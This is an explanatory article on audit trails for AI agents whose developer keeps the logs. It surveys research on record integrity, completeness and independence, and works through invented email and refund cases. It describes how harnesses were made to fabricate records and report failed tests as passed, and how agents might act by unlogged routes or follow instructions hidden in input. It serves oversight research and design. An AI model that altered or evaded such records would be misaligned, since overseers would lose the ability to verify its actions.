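# Logging and Oversight of AI Agents When the Developer Keeps the Records

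## Why the developer's own records are in question

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software to carry out a task with limited human direction, such as repairing a company's code, cancelling a hotel booking or answering customers' email. Agent logging means recording those actions as they happen, so that somebody can later work out what the agent did, when, and with whose permission. The developer, meaning the company that built the model, often also runs the agent, watches it for misbehaviour and stores the log. A regulator, a customer or an injured third party who wants to know what happened then has to ask the developer for evidence about its own product. Banks, nuclear plants, road hauliers and police forces have also long kept the records used to check their own conduct, and outsiders have created safeguards for each of them.

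### From tool calls to audit trails

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent the more it acts directly in the world over long periods, with little human intervention or instruction on how to proceed. An image classifier ranks low on this scale, well below a language model that can plan and book a holiday.

The model at the centre of an agent only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, reads that text, passes any requests in it to other software, and returns the results. Each request, for example to run a command, send an email or look up a customer, is called a tool call. The model reads the result and makes its next request, and this repeats until the task ends. The transcript is the full sequence of inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results from one run. OpenAI's *Trace grading* documentation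 uses "trace" for much the same thing.

An agent's transcript may not match what happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking agent that ends its transcript by saying the flight is booked. Only the booking database can show whether a reservation exists.

Not every log is an audit trail. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities, and an *audit trail* as a record sufficient to reconstruct and examine a sequence of events from inception to result. "Email sent, 15:40" is enough for a log entry, but an audit trail would also need the recipient, the attachment, the person on whose behalf the agent acted and the permission that covered the message. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes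 such a trail as evidence designed for the auditor, the regulator and the incident responder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that authorised parties should be able to verify the agent's decisions and actions as well as reconstruct them.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that engineers can design an agent to produce detailed records of its activities automatically, which nobody can do with a human employee. The difficulty is who produces those records and who keeps them.

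### Two overlaps

The harness usually writes the log of an agent's actions, but an agent with permission to edit files and run commands may be able to reach where the log is stored. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model review the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, citing the file and line for each verdict, and had a model from another vendor repeat the review. In all sixteen, only the harness wrote the record. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the software under examination, and the best three kept only an append-only log written by that same software.

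A developer may run the agent, monitor it and hold the log. This problem is separate from the agent's access to its own log, but people often discuss the two as one, so a fix for the agent's access can be mistaken for a fix for both. If the developer sends each entry, as it occurs, to a logging server that the agent cannot reach, the agent can no longer alter the entry, but the developer's administrators still can. The developer also still decides what the server records, how long it keeps the data and who receives a copy.

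*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) rates evidence about an agent from 0 to 3 by the strongest adversary it withstands. An agent's own account scores 0. Logs under the provider's control score 1 because they withstand tampering by the agent, but the provider or the operator (whoever runs the agent) can rewrite them. Outside witnesses raise the score to 2 by exposing later rewriting. A score of 3 requires protected computing that also exposes fabrication that happens before the record is committed. In the paper's worked example, which was not tested experimentally, a firm's internal audit team uses a second agent to check a purchasing agent against the provider's logs. If an operator later edits the list of exceptions, even a diligent team cannot detect the change.

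The logging server in the example above therefore moves a developer from 0 to 1. For the same reason, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), which explains how to state claims so that records can settle them, defines the audited party as "the agent and the team that runs it".

### Integrity, completeness and independence

Three properties of records recur throughout this subject: integrity, completeness and independence. A record has integrity if nobody has changed or removed an entry after it was written, and it is complete if every relevant action was logged. It is independent if it comes from a system that the monitored party does not control. Independence is always relative to a particular party, so a log kept by the developer's security team can be independent of the agent but not of the developer.

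The properties come apart easily. Imagine a travel company whose agent sends ten emails to hotels in one afternoon.

- The company's own signed log lists nine of the ten, and nobody has touched it since. It has integrity. It is incomplete, and the company wrote it.
- The company's support database received an entry for all ten, but an employee later changed the recipient in one of them. That record was complete and has lost its integrity, and it too comes from the company.
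- An outside email provider kept its own delivery record, which is independent of both the agent and the company. Only seven of the emails went through that provider, however, and a clean-up job has since deleted two of the entries.

Developers can use well-understood cryptography to show that a log has not been altered since it was written, and Zhao observes that such tamper-evident logs are often offered as audit trails. But this does not show that the log was accurate to begin with. Dai and colleagues had one harness cryptographically seal its own record, then made it write false records in 28 runs. It left out a reply from the model in half of the runs and invented a sentence in the other half. The seal verified in all 28 because nothing had changed after the false record was written.

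### Four ways a record fails an outsider

An outsider who relies on a record can go wrong if nobody recorded the action, somebody changed the entry, the custodian withheld the record, or the reader misunderstood it.

Actions can go unrecorded without bad intent. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved a record that contained neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found replies that were rejected and left unrecorded, for this reason or one other, in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. Every entry in those records was true, and the records looked orderly. Across 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, the researchers counted 33 that would mislead a reader. Nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent,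 and nothing inside them showed that they were misleading.

Changed entries are hard to spot by reading. The same researchers made one careful alteration in each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had tampered with them. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview flagged 85% and 42%. Human annotators, by majority of three, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the clean ones. The researchers had screened out obvious alterations, so cruder ones would be caught more often than these figures suggest.

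A developer that has logged an agent's actions can still keep the record from outsiders by refusing a request, supplying only a summary, or letting a short retention period run out before anyone asks. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes another case, in which the operator has a complete technical record but the person whose booking the agent cancelled has no notice, no reference number for the action and no way to get it corrected. An outsider who finds no entry for an action cannot tell whether it never happened, was not recorded, or is recorded in a file that the developer has not handed over.

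Readers can misunderstand a record even when it is intact and available. A common mistake is to treat the agent's own commentary as evidence. Dai and colleagues asked three AI models to identify which parts of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words, and the models overstated that share by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points. Readers also mistake partial records for complete ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification company that surveyed 3,413 public internet addresses and found 74 where its reading had stopped at exactly the instrument's limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A signature over such a reading would be valid but would cover only the first eight megabytes.

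### Supervision before, during and after

Human supervision of agents depends on records at three moments. The first is before an action, when a person may have to approve it based on the description on the screen. If the agent's summary omits an affected account, the person approves something different from what the agent then does. Shi and DiFranzo want approval to come just before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, because a checkpoint placed after the payment "records consent too late". They also warn against asking at every step, because people get tired and start clicking out of habit. Zhao points out that the agent being controlled often records the approvals for its own actions, so the evidence of human supervision may come from the agent's side.

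People are mostly too slow to check an agent's actions during a run, so monitoring software checks them as they occur and can flag or stop them. Chan and colleagues think this works best for clear rules, such as spending caps and bans on certain tools or on leaking sensitive data, because the monitor has to decide at once. They also stress that monitoring does not require storage, just as a chat filter can delete a message without anyone keeping the conversation. An operator can therefore monitor every action and retain nothing, which protects users but leaves no way to find out later what the monitor missed.

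Review after the fact relies on stored transcripts and logs. It comes too late to prevent the action under review, but it can find harm that becomes recognisable only with time. Chan and colleagues imagine a hiring agent that screens, interviews and selects staff over a long period, with a bias that shows only when its decisions are examined together. Because outsiders are seldom present when an agent acts, review is the form of supervision most open to them, but it is also the form most exposed to all four failures.

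*Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, while Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee them, so logging alone does not satisfy the oversight requirement. The Act also has deployers keep the logs that are under their control, and so treats it as normal for the party that runs the system to hold its records. Zhao gives the starting dates for both articles as 2 December 2027 for one class of high-risk system and 2 August 2028 for the other. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or the product it belongs to.

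### The 2024 division into identifiers, monitoring and logs

Much of this subject's vocabulary comes from Chan and colleagues, who asked how society could learn "where, why, how, and by whom" people use AI agents. They sorted the possible measures into three groups. Agent identifiers show other parties that they are dealing with an agent, and perhaps which one. For example, a bank might receive a payment request with an identifier and details of the agent's developer, user and permitted tools. Real-time monitoring is the running check described above. Activity logs keep certain inputs and outputs for later investigation, in detail that can range from a brief summary to everything the agent did. Chan and colleagues tied how intrusive the measures should be to the level of risk, and they stopped short of recommending immediate adoption because they wanted the downsides understood first.

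Most of the scheme relies on what Chan and colleagues call the deployer, here the operator, because whoever runs an agent can by default see all its inputs and outputs, whereas an airline or a bank sees only the requests that reach its own service. They note in a footnote that the deployers in question "also happen to be developers", which means that developers would keep the records of their own agents. The paper's concerns about deployers' power, however, are mainly about surveillance of users and customer lock-in. If the operator's log is the only one, it scores 1 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's later scale. Chan and colleagues also wanted tool and service providers to keep logs, and a provider that the developer does not control could supply an independent record of the requests it received.

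### The case for custody and the case for doubt

Developers have good reasons to keep the records themselves. A full transcript can expose proprietary reasoning, as Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge, and reveal a developer's methods to competitors. It can also compromise customers' privacy. Chan and colleagues argue that if agents take over many of people's activities, information about the agents amounts to information about the people, and an agent with access to someone's files may record personal data throughout its log. Business customers have asked for less logging for these reasons. In 2024, some cloud companies offered "no-logging" terms, and Google's version kept logs for only 72 hours.

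Security is another reason to leave the logs with the developer. Rich logs can contain credentials and private records, and every additional copy gives attackers another target. The operator can also respond faster, because it already sees the agent's activity and can pause a suspicious payment while it is still pending. An outside custodian would first have to notice the problem, understand the system and contact the operator.

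Privacy seems the hardest of these objections to answer, because it protects people who are not under examination. Still, it is a reason to limit who can read which records, but hardly a reason for one party to keep them all. Chan and colleagues suggest that access could vary in detail, from aggregate statistics to de-identified records to identifiable ones, and in amount, from approved searches to the full set. An outsider who cannot read a log could also hold proof that it has not changed.

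Outsiders can doubt a developer's records without assuming that the developer lies. A developer that examines its own incident has a product to sell and may fear a lawsuit. Even an honest developer makes dozens of small decisions about what to log, keep and disclose. SWE-agent's missing entries, for example, came from ordinary software design. Chan and colleagues point out that in other settings, people don't rely only on the word of those who act for them. Shareholders have financial audits, and citizens have freedom of information requests. Dai and colleagues use the courtroom term "hearsay" for a record that only its writer vouches for.

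Developers and researchers have published little that resolves this doubt. Shi and DiFranzo searched 63 public documents on agent systems, including 46 research papers, for signs of each safeguard. Monitoring or traces were clearly visible in 37 documents, and a checker clearly separate from the agent, or working from different evidence, was visible in 4. One person did the primary coding, and the sample was not representative. Companies may also have independent checks that they do not describe publicly, but outsiders cannot give them credit for those.

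## Deciding what the records must prove

"Every external action is logged" is a common claim about AI agents, but nobody can check it without specifying which actions count, what period it covers, and which record would reveal a missing action. "Our agent is safe" is worse, because no log could settle it. Anyone who builds or judges an agent's records should therefore start with the claim and work out which records are needed to check it. If the software doesn't capture a field during the run, it usually can't be recovered later.

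### Stating the claim

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reads the evidence:

- the policy the agent is supposed to follow, and which version of it;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
- the rule for getting from those records to a verdict.

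The pattern comes from accountancy. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, a practitioner checks before accepting a job whether suitable criteria exist and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained. Zhao borrows only this structure, leaving out how large an error has to be to matter, how to sample, and whether the auditor is independent, and the resulting verdicts are not audit opinions.

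To support the claim that every external action is logged, the records would have to include a second log, made at a point every external action must pass through and not written by the agent. The auditor would check each log against the other, comparing details such as the recipient as well as whether an action occurred. Even if the two logs matched perfectly, an action could have bypassed both.

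Claims about test results need the same care. Zhao reran a benchmark for methods that spot agents with more permissions than their task needs. Some of the same researchers had built the benchmark. A set of rules based on published security guidance scored 0.654 out of 1, where misses and false alarms both lower the score. Flagging every agent scored 0.601 and did slightly better than the rules on two of the six data sources. A developer could mislead a buyer by truthfully quoting the 0.654 without also giving the score for flagging every agent and the results for each source.

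### What a verdict on one action needs

Zhao's method extends a framework for judging single actions. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) set out that framework earlier the same year. In the paper's example, a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service and sends an email on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. A defensible verdict on the email has five parts: what the agent did, in what context, whether the action complied with policy, who was responsible, and what protects the record from alteration.

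Any of the five can fail while the others hold. If the log shows a database call but not the query, the auditor cannot tell what the agent looked up. A log that shows the query and the email may still omit that a policy check blocked the first draft and that a person approved the second, so the auditor cannot tell a routine message from an attempt to get around the policy. If one agent hands a task to another and the log names only the agent that made the final call, the auditor cannot establish responsibility.

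Nian and colleagues allow a compliance check three results: "comply", "violate", or undecidable from the record. They prove that if a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the policy is undecidable however many events the system logged. For example, a million entries without an approval field cannot show whether a person approved a payment. They admit that the proof is not deep, but in practice it means that one omission from the log's design can make a whole class of policies impossible to check.

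Current guidance allows such omissions. *AI-Auth* (Kasselman, 2026), a draft written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, lists the minimum that an agent's audit log must record. The list includes the action requested but not its details, such as the recipient of an email. A firm could record everything on the list and still be unable to show that an email went to the approved address. A newer draft has replaced this one, according to the IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* page, but Zhao found the same gap in the newer draft.

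Recording more need not slow the agent down much. Nian and colleagues tested software that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record of the call, its arguments and the decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. This comparison doesn't cover storage or privacy. Reconstructing events afterwards is a poor substitute for recording them. In tests with four to six agents working together, a method that hides statistical signals in each agent's text correctly attributed 82 to 87% of the text without logs, but it could not show whether anyone had followed a policy.

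Nian and colleagues grade a record's integrity from 0 to 3, with 0 for no protection, 1 for append-only, 2 for hash-chained (each entry is mathematically tied to the one before) and 3 for signed. A log signed by the developer that keeps it gets a 3. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, which also runs from 0 to 3, the same log gets only a 1 unless an outsider holds something to compare it with. A developer that advertises "level 3" records should say which scale it is using.

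### Contradicted, supported or undecidable

Verdicts on individual actions are not enough to prove a claim about every action in a month. Zhao assigns such a claim one of three verdicts.

The claim is *contradicted* when the records establish that the agent took an action that was within the claim's scope and broke the policy. One such action is enough, even if most of the other records are missing, because the claim uses the word "every". When the violation depends on something being absent, such as a required permission, the auditor can treat a missing entry as proof that nobody gave permission only if the record that should contain it is complete for the relevant period.

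The claim is *supported* when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions conforms. This standard is much harder to meet. An auditor who has checked 500 emails and found them all in order has not supported the claim if another email might be missing from the records.

In all other cases the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor has to name the record that is missing.

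### The document agent and the March emails

Zhao works through these verdicts in a teaching example with invented records. No agent was run, so the example illustrates the reasoning but is not evidence of how often real deployments go wrong.

A firm has an agent that summarises the documents in one folder and emails them. The firm says that "a person approves every external email". Zhao rewrites this as a claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 met version 3 of a policy called P-7. The policy requires a permission from an authorisation server, called a grant, that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file does. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out, though one grant can cover a batch of documents for the same recipient. The rewritten claim is narrower than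 the firm's because it doesn't cover emails without attachments.

Three logs are relevant to the claim. The agent writes the first, and the authorisation server writes the second, adding an entry each time it grants authorisation. The mail gateway, which all external email must pass through, keeps the third. It records each delivery and computes the attachment's hash itself.

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It shows that the agent may email any address, although its task involves only one outside lawyer, and that the firm has set up an approval step. The auditor can tell from this what the agent could do in March but not what it did, and so cannot determine whether the claim is true.

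In State B, the auditor also has all three logs for one email, tx-19. At 10:02:11 the server recorded that a user had approved a grant for a particular recipient and attachment. Four seconds later the gateway delivered that attachment to that recipient, and the same grant appears in the agent's log. The email therefore met P-7, but the claim about March remains undecidable because the auditor still has to match every other delivery.

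State C adds tx-23, an email the agent sent to a press address on 6 March. The agent's chat interface had logged a confirmation under the user's account, and the gateway recorded the delivery. But the server's log, which is complete for the period in which anyone could have issued a grant, contains none for this email, so the claim is now contradicted. Without that log, the auditor would have only a delivery and an apparent approval. Under Kasselman's draft, confirmations in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and have to be tied to a grant.

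State D concerns the email tx-31. The agent's log names no grant for it and lacks the reference number that would link it to the other logs. The firm also lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. A valid grant may have existed, so the email is undecidable. Zhao would count reporting a violation as an error, but would report the lost log as a separate failure. If the firm had instead lost the log for the hours before tx-23, that email would have become undecidable, and the records would no longer contradict the claim.

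This gives a firm with something to hide an incentive to lose its logs, because a missing log hurts it less than a damaging one. Zhao leaves open whether silence should ever count as a violation. A customer's contract or a regulator could penalize the missing record itself, which would remove much of the incentive without anyone having to guess what the record contained.

In State E, the agent's log has valid signatures and an unbroken hash chain. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. A gateway record of which program sent each message would help. If a person sent the fourth email, it falls outside the claim. The server holds no grant for that email, so if the agent sent it and the server's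 log is complete, the auditor has found another violation.

### Three conditions for supporting a claim

Zhao draws three conditions from the case and proves that, under stated assumptions, no auditor can support a claim without them. Auditors in other fields already test for all three, but AI agents make them harder to meet.

**An independent record.** Suppose an agent sends emails *a* and *b* with valid grants and email *c* without one, and leaves *c* out of its log. Its log is identical to that of an agent that sent only *a* and *b*, so an auditor who reads only the log must give both agents the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong for the first agent and "contradicted" would be wrong for the second, so the auditor can only answer "undecidable". The general proof has the same form. If somebody could add a violating action to the history without changing any record outside the audited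 party's control, no reliable rule can return "supported".

Dai and colleagues tested what an independent record adds. They kept a ledger outside the harness that recorded the harness's traffic with the model and its actions on the computer, then checked this ledger and the harness's own record against each other. The comparison exposed all 28 false records that had passed the harness's own seal. On 84 later runs, using rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so records from a long deployment with many tools could be much harder to reconcile.

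Where the ledger sits also matters. In another test, the researchers made the harness report failed software tests as passed, both to the model and in its own record. The ledger of model traffic contained the same falsehood, but the separate log of what had run on the computer exposed it in all 11 runs where a test had failed. For the March emails, a second copy of the agent's conversation would similarly be less useful than the gateway's record of outgoing mail.

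If the policy requires approval of a particular recipient and attachment, an independent record that the user approved "an email" is not enough. The independent records would look the same if the user had approved a different recipient, so the argument about identical logs applies again, and the auditor can't tell the two cases apart. P-7 therefore uses the attachment's hash. A coarser check, such as comparing lengths, can miss most changes. In the internet survey that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, 298 pages changed between readings, and 294 of them were exactly as long as before.

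**Completeness must be tested separately from integrity.** A signed log can still be incomplete. If the agent leaves an email out of the log, the entries it did write still verify. Checkpoints, which are short signed summaries of a log at one moment, do not change this, even if an outsider holds them.

The independent record can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every record a conclusion depends on should include a declaration of its scope, stating whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what it excludes and why. Without this declaration, an auditor could use the record only to draw conclusions about the part observed. In the March case, the IT team would have to say whether its export of the gateway log ran to the end, whether it covered every outgoing mail server, and which messages it had filtered out.

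### How far the proofs depend on their assumptions

Zhao assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, that independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party cannot alter or forge those writers' records. Zhao also assumes that an approval made under a signed-in account comes from the account's owner.

These assumptions are generous, since Dai and colleagues showed that a harness can be made to invent entries, and people do share passwords. But dropping them hardly affects the impossibility results. If the audited party can also fabricate entries, more histories are consistent with the same log, and a claim is even harder to support.

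Contradictions are more open to doubt. In State C, the gateway shows that tx-23 came from the agent's account, but State E shows that a person could have used that account. Only the agent's own log entry ties tx-23 to the agent. That entry is probably good evidence, since few firms would invent a violation by their own agent, but it depends on the assumption that the log was not fabricated.

The three conditions are also necessary but not sufficient. A firm could meet them all for email and still have an agent that sends files through a web form, which bypasses the mail gateway.

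### What the method leaves unsettled

No log in the March case can show what the user understood or intended. A grant shows that a signed-in account approved a recipient and a file, but not that the person opened the file or noticed that the address belonged to the press. A copy of the approval screen would help by showing what the person had a chance to read, but it would not show that they read it.

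The method also works poorly for policies that depend on meaning. Zhao concentrates on structural policies, which a machine can check from fields in a record, as do Nian and colleagues. "Disclose no identifying information" needs more than that, because somebody has to read the attachment and judge whether it identifies anyone. A firm could substitute a structural rule, such as one that bars the agent from making external calls after opening customer data unless the data has gone through a cleaning step. Records can establish whether the agent followed that rule, but a document can still identify someone after going through the cleaning step.

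There is no evidence yet of how well the method works when auditors use it. Zhao proposes testing it by planting known violations in complete records, deleting fields or whole logs, and then counting the correct verdicts and false accusations and timing each check.

All three writers in the March case belong to the same firm, which is the most serious limit for developers that keep their own records. The identity team exports the grant log, the IT team exports the gateway log, and no outsider holds a checkpoint. The proofs treat those teams as independent because they define the audited party as the agent and the team that runs it. This is reasonable if the firm's managers want to know whether that team followed P-7. But a customer in a dispute with the firm has to treat the whole firm as the audited party. That leaves no independent record, so by Zhao's argument the claim can never be supported,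 although the firm's records can still count against the firm.

### Whom the record must hold against

The safeguards a record needs depend on who might falsify it. If only the agent might, it is enough to have other software write the log, as long as the agent cannot change it.

Employees pose a different problem because some of them administer the logging system. CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users*, which reproduces a NIST security control, warns that people with privileged access who are also under audit may block the logging or alter the records. The control allows only a named group to manage the log. Open Security Architecture lists related NIST controls that put the log on a physically separate system and require two people to authorise moving or deleting records. These measures make it hard for one person to tamper with the log alone, but the firm as a whole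 could still rewrite it.

To guard against tampering by the firm itself, some of the evidence has to come from outside. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, applies the same principle to financial audits in *AS 1105*, which rates evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence from internal sources alone. In the March case, an outside email provider could supply the delivery log, but that would not be enough because the firm could still add a backdated grant to its own server. Ghanem and Al-Bander score evidence by the weakest record that the conclusion needs, which here is the grant log. An outside witness would have to hold checkpoints of that log from before the dispute.

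A company that runs an agent on another firm's model can offer the provider's stored copies of model calls as independent evidence. When Dai and colleagues retrieved such copies for 708 calls, every copy matched their ledger exactly, and the operator could not have altered the copies. A developer that runs an agent on its own model lacks this outside evidence because it is also the provider.

| The record must hold against | Minimum safeguard | What the safeguard leaves open |
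|---|---|---|
| The agent | Software outside the agent's control records each action in scope, and the agent cannot alter or delete the entries. | An administrator can edit the log, and actions that bypass the recording software leave no entry. |
| A single employee | The log is also on a separate system, a named group manages it, and two people must authorise any move or deletion. | Employees acting together, or on management's orders, can rewrite the log. |
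| The developer as a firm | An outside party writes its own record of the actions, and an outside witness holds checkpoints of every internal log that the verdict needs. | Actions may never reach the outside writer, and the developer can write a false entry before the first checkpoint. |

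## What to record and where to capture it

Before the agent runs, the developer has to choose which fields to record, because one missing field can make a policy impossible to check. The developer also has to choose the capture point, the place in the system where software writes the entry. This choice determines how far an auditor can rely on the entry.

### A model record

In an invented example, a shop's customer-service agent refunds £240. The shop's refund policy, R-12, lets the agent refund up to £100 on its own and requires a supervisor's approval above that. A usable record would identify the agent and the person it acted for, and would also contain roughly the following.

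| Field | Entry for the refund | What nobody can check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Requested 14:03:07 UTC, completed 14:03:09 | Whether the approval came before the refund |
| Model and tool versions | Model 4.2, harness 2.8, refund tool 3.1 | Whether an update caused a mistake, and which other refunds it affected |
| Action and arguments | Refund £240 on order 8841 to the original card | Whether the amount was within the limit and went to the right customer |
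| Result | Completed, payment provider's reference 55019 | Whether money moved, or the request failed or met a refusal |
| Policy version and decision | R-12, version 4: approval required | Whether the refund broke the rules of that day rather than today's |
| Approval | Grant 771: supervisor approved £240 on order 8841 at 14:02:51 | Whether a person approved this refund or a different one |
| Correlation identifier | c-90313, which the payment provider also stores | Whether an entry in another log concerns the same refund |
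| Writer of the entry | Tool gateway | Whether the agent could have written or altered the entry |

Some of these fields are easy to fill in badly. If the approval field contains only "approved, 14:02" and the agent then refunds £420, nobody can show that the supervisor had agreed to £240. The approval in the table came sixteen seconds before the request, so a clock that is half a minute slow could reverse their recorded order. An auditor should compare the recorded times with the payment provider's.

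Many agents use "skills", which are written instructions for reaching a goal with the available tools. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) points out that one skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding context. An entry such as "used refund skill 1.3" would not show what the agent did, so the record has to list each call.

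### Three field lists from 2026

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a complete log format with named fields. It is an individual submission to the IETF, not a standard, and its IETF page showed no working group behind it. Kasselman's draft, now known as AIMS, is further along because an IETF working group has adopted it. The July 2026 version (IETF, 2026) mostly covers how agents prove their identity and obtain permission, and it gives only a minimum list for audit logs. The Singapore Consensus advises developers on what to capture but doesn't define a format.

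| Field | Sharif's format | AIMS draft | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Required | Required | Not listed |
| Model version | Optional | Not listed | Not listed |
| Tool version | Optional | Not listed | Not listed |
| Arguments | Hash only | Not listed | Listed |
| Result | Required | Not listed | Listed |
| Policy version | Optional policy name, no version | Not listed | Not listed |
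| Approval | Optional field for human overrides, separate entries for referrals to a person | Authorisation decision | Not listed |
| Correlation identifier | Required within the log | Required | Not listed |
| Reasoning | Optional hash | Not listed | Listed |

None of the three lists would be enough on its own to settle the refund case. A log that met only the AIMS minimum would omit the refund amount and whether the payment went through, just as it would omit an email's recipient. AIMS does require a record of the risk assessment that influenced a decision, which is optional in Sharif's format, and of any later withdrawal of permission, with its cause. These records would help an auditor find out why an agent lost access halfway through a task.

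Sharif's format has the opposite weakness. It covers results well but bans raw inputs and outputs from the record and stores hashes of them instead. An auditor can use the hash to confirm that a copy of the refund request is genuine, but not to read the £240 amount or compare it with the limit. The original has to be kept in a separate store, linked by the record's number. The format lets the operator decide whether to keep one, so a fully conforming log may not be enough to decide R-12.

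The March 2026 version of Sharif's format also allowed an operator to write every entry after the event, so a log could describe a policy check without showing that it took place before the action. The August version adds a field for when the entry was written relative to the action. For high-risk systems, it requires an entry before any action that changes an outside system, moves money or delegates work, and says a second should follow afterwards. "Success" means "allowed to proceed" in the earlier entry and "completed" in the later one, so someone who counts successes without checking the timing field would count many actions twice and include some that never happened.

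Sharif's format also treats each run as a unit. The opening entry should list the tools available to the agent and include a hash of its configuration, and the closing entry should give the number of records. An auditor can use that count to check quickly for lost entries, though the same software writes both the count and the entries.

Vendors' advice is less detailed. In *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, Amazon Web Services suggests seven standard fields: time, trace, agent, session, type of operation, decision rationale and outcome. A developer following this list would record why the agent made the refund but not how much it paid.

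### What recorded reasoning adds

Most current models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and that text can explain things that a list of actions can't. The Singapore Consensus asks developers to record how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Suppose the agent sent the £240 to the wrong customer. Its reasoning might show that it confused two orders, or that it followed an instruction hidden in a customer's message. The shop would fix these problems differently, but the log of actions would look the same in both cases.

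Reasoning is weak evidence of what happened, because the model writes it before other software carries out the action. A call can fail or be refused after the model has written "I will now issue the refund". Pirch and colleagues point out that the text a user sees may also be incomplete, since the agent and chat channel settings determine which parts of the transcript appear.

An auditor should use the agent's logged reasoning to form possible explanations for its behavior, then test each one against the logged actions. If the agent mentions an approval in its reasoning, the auditor should look for a record of that approval. If there is none, the auditor should investigate and not treat the mention as evidence that approval was given.

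Operators may still hesitate to store an agent's reasoning, because it can repeat anything the agent has read, including passwords and medical details. Sharif's compromise is to store a hash of the reasoning. The hash can later prove that a text is the original, but only if somebody kept the text.

### Five capture points

A request passes through several systems between the model and its effect, and each of them can write a record.

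The easiest way to capture records is to have the agent write them, since a developer only has to instruct it to note what it does. But the agent, or anyone who gains control of its instructions, can omit or misstate any entry. After the agent sends a request, it can also learn what happened only from the reply. Sharif's format permits self-recording at the two lowest of its five trust levels and recommends a separate writer at the three higher levels.

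The harness can record much more, because it handles every reply from the model and every result. Its message list is usually the best single source for a transcript, but the operator can alter it, and sometimes the agent can too. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the software controlled file access at the same privilege level at which it processed incoming text, so a log on the same machine would have had little protection. The harness also doesn't track what programs do after it starts them. If the agent runs a script that sends 300 emails, the harness may record only a single command.

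A tool gateway is a separate service that the agent's tool requests pass through. It can write one entry before it forwards a request and another when the reply arrives. It would record all 300 emails if the script had to send them through it, but it misses anything that takes another route, such as an edit to a local file or a direct connection to a website. Whoever runs the gateway can also alter its log. Sharif argues that an independent recorder "has no incentive to omit or alter records", which is plausible if an outside firm runs it. A gateway run by the developer is independent only of the agent, and the developer may well have an incentive to omit or alter records.

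Network equipment can record connections that bypass the gateway, so its log is a good way to check whether the gateway records every connection. Encryption hides the contents, so the log would show that the agent's machine exchanged data with the payment provider for two seconds, but not that the agent made a refund. Actions that stay on one machine don't appear in the network log. The network's administrators can alter the log, and so can the cloud company if it runs the network.

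The receiving system, here the payment provider, records the effect itself. This record is the strongest evidence that the refund took place, and the developer can't change it if an outside company runs the system. The AWS guide recommends supplementing the agent's own logs with logs of this kind, which record requests as they reach the cloud service. The receiving system's log covers only its own service, and it leaves out requests that never arrived, the agent's reasons and the policy check. When the agent changes the shop's customer database, the receiving system belongs to the shop, which can edit that record as easily as any other.

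Tallam proposes combining such sources in an architecture where one component decides whether an action may go ahead, controls on the network, identity, device and data carry out the decision, and a single record links the decision to what each control did. This would spare auditors much of the matching, but they would still need access to the original logs, because a merged record is only as independent as the party that merges it.

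When an agent can spend money or change other people's data, recording only at the harness is hard to defend. A sensible minimum would also include records from a gateway the agent can't bypass and, for consequential actions, from the receiving system.

### Matching two logs in both directions

Two logs are more useful than one only if somebody compares them entry by entry. Suppose the shop's harness and its tool gateway each logged 10,000 external requests on one day, but only 9,940 requests appear in both logs. Each log also has 60 entries that the other lacks. Matching entries by correlation identifier would reveal these discrepancies, which comparing totals would miss.

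The auditor starts with the 60 entries that appear only in the harness log. The harness blocked 52 of these requests before sending them and logged the refusals. It logged the other eight as completed, but the gateway has no record of them. The gateway may have lost the entries, the requests may have taken another route, or the harness may have logged actions that never happened.

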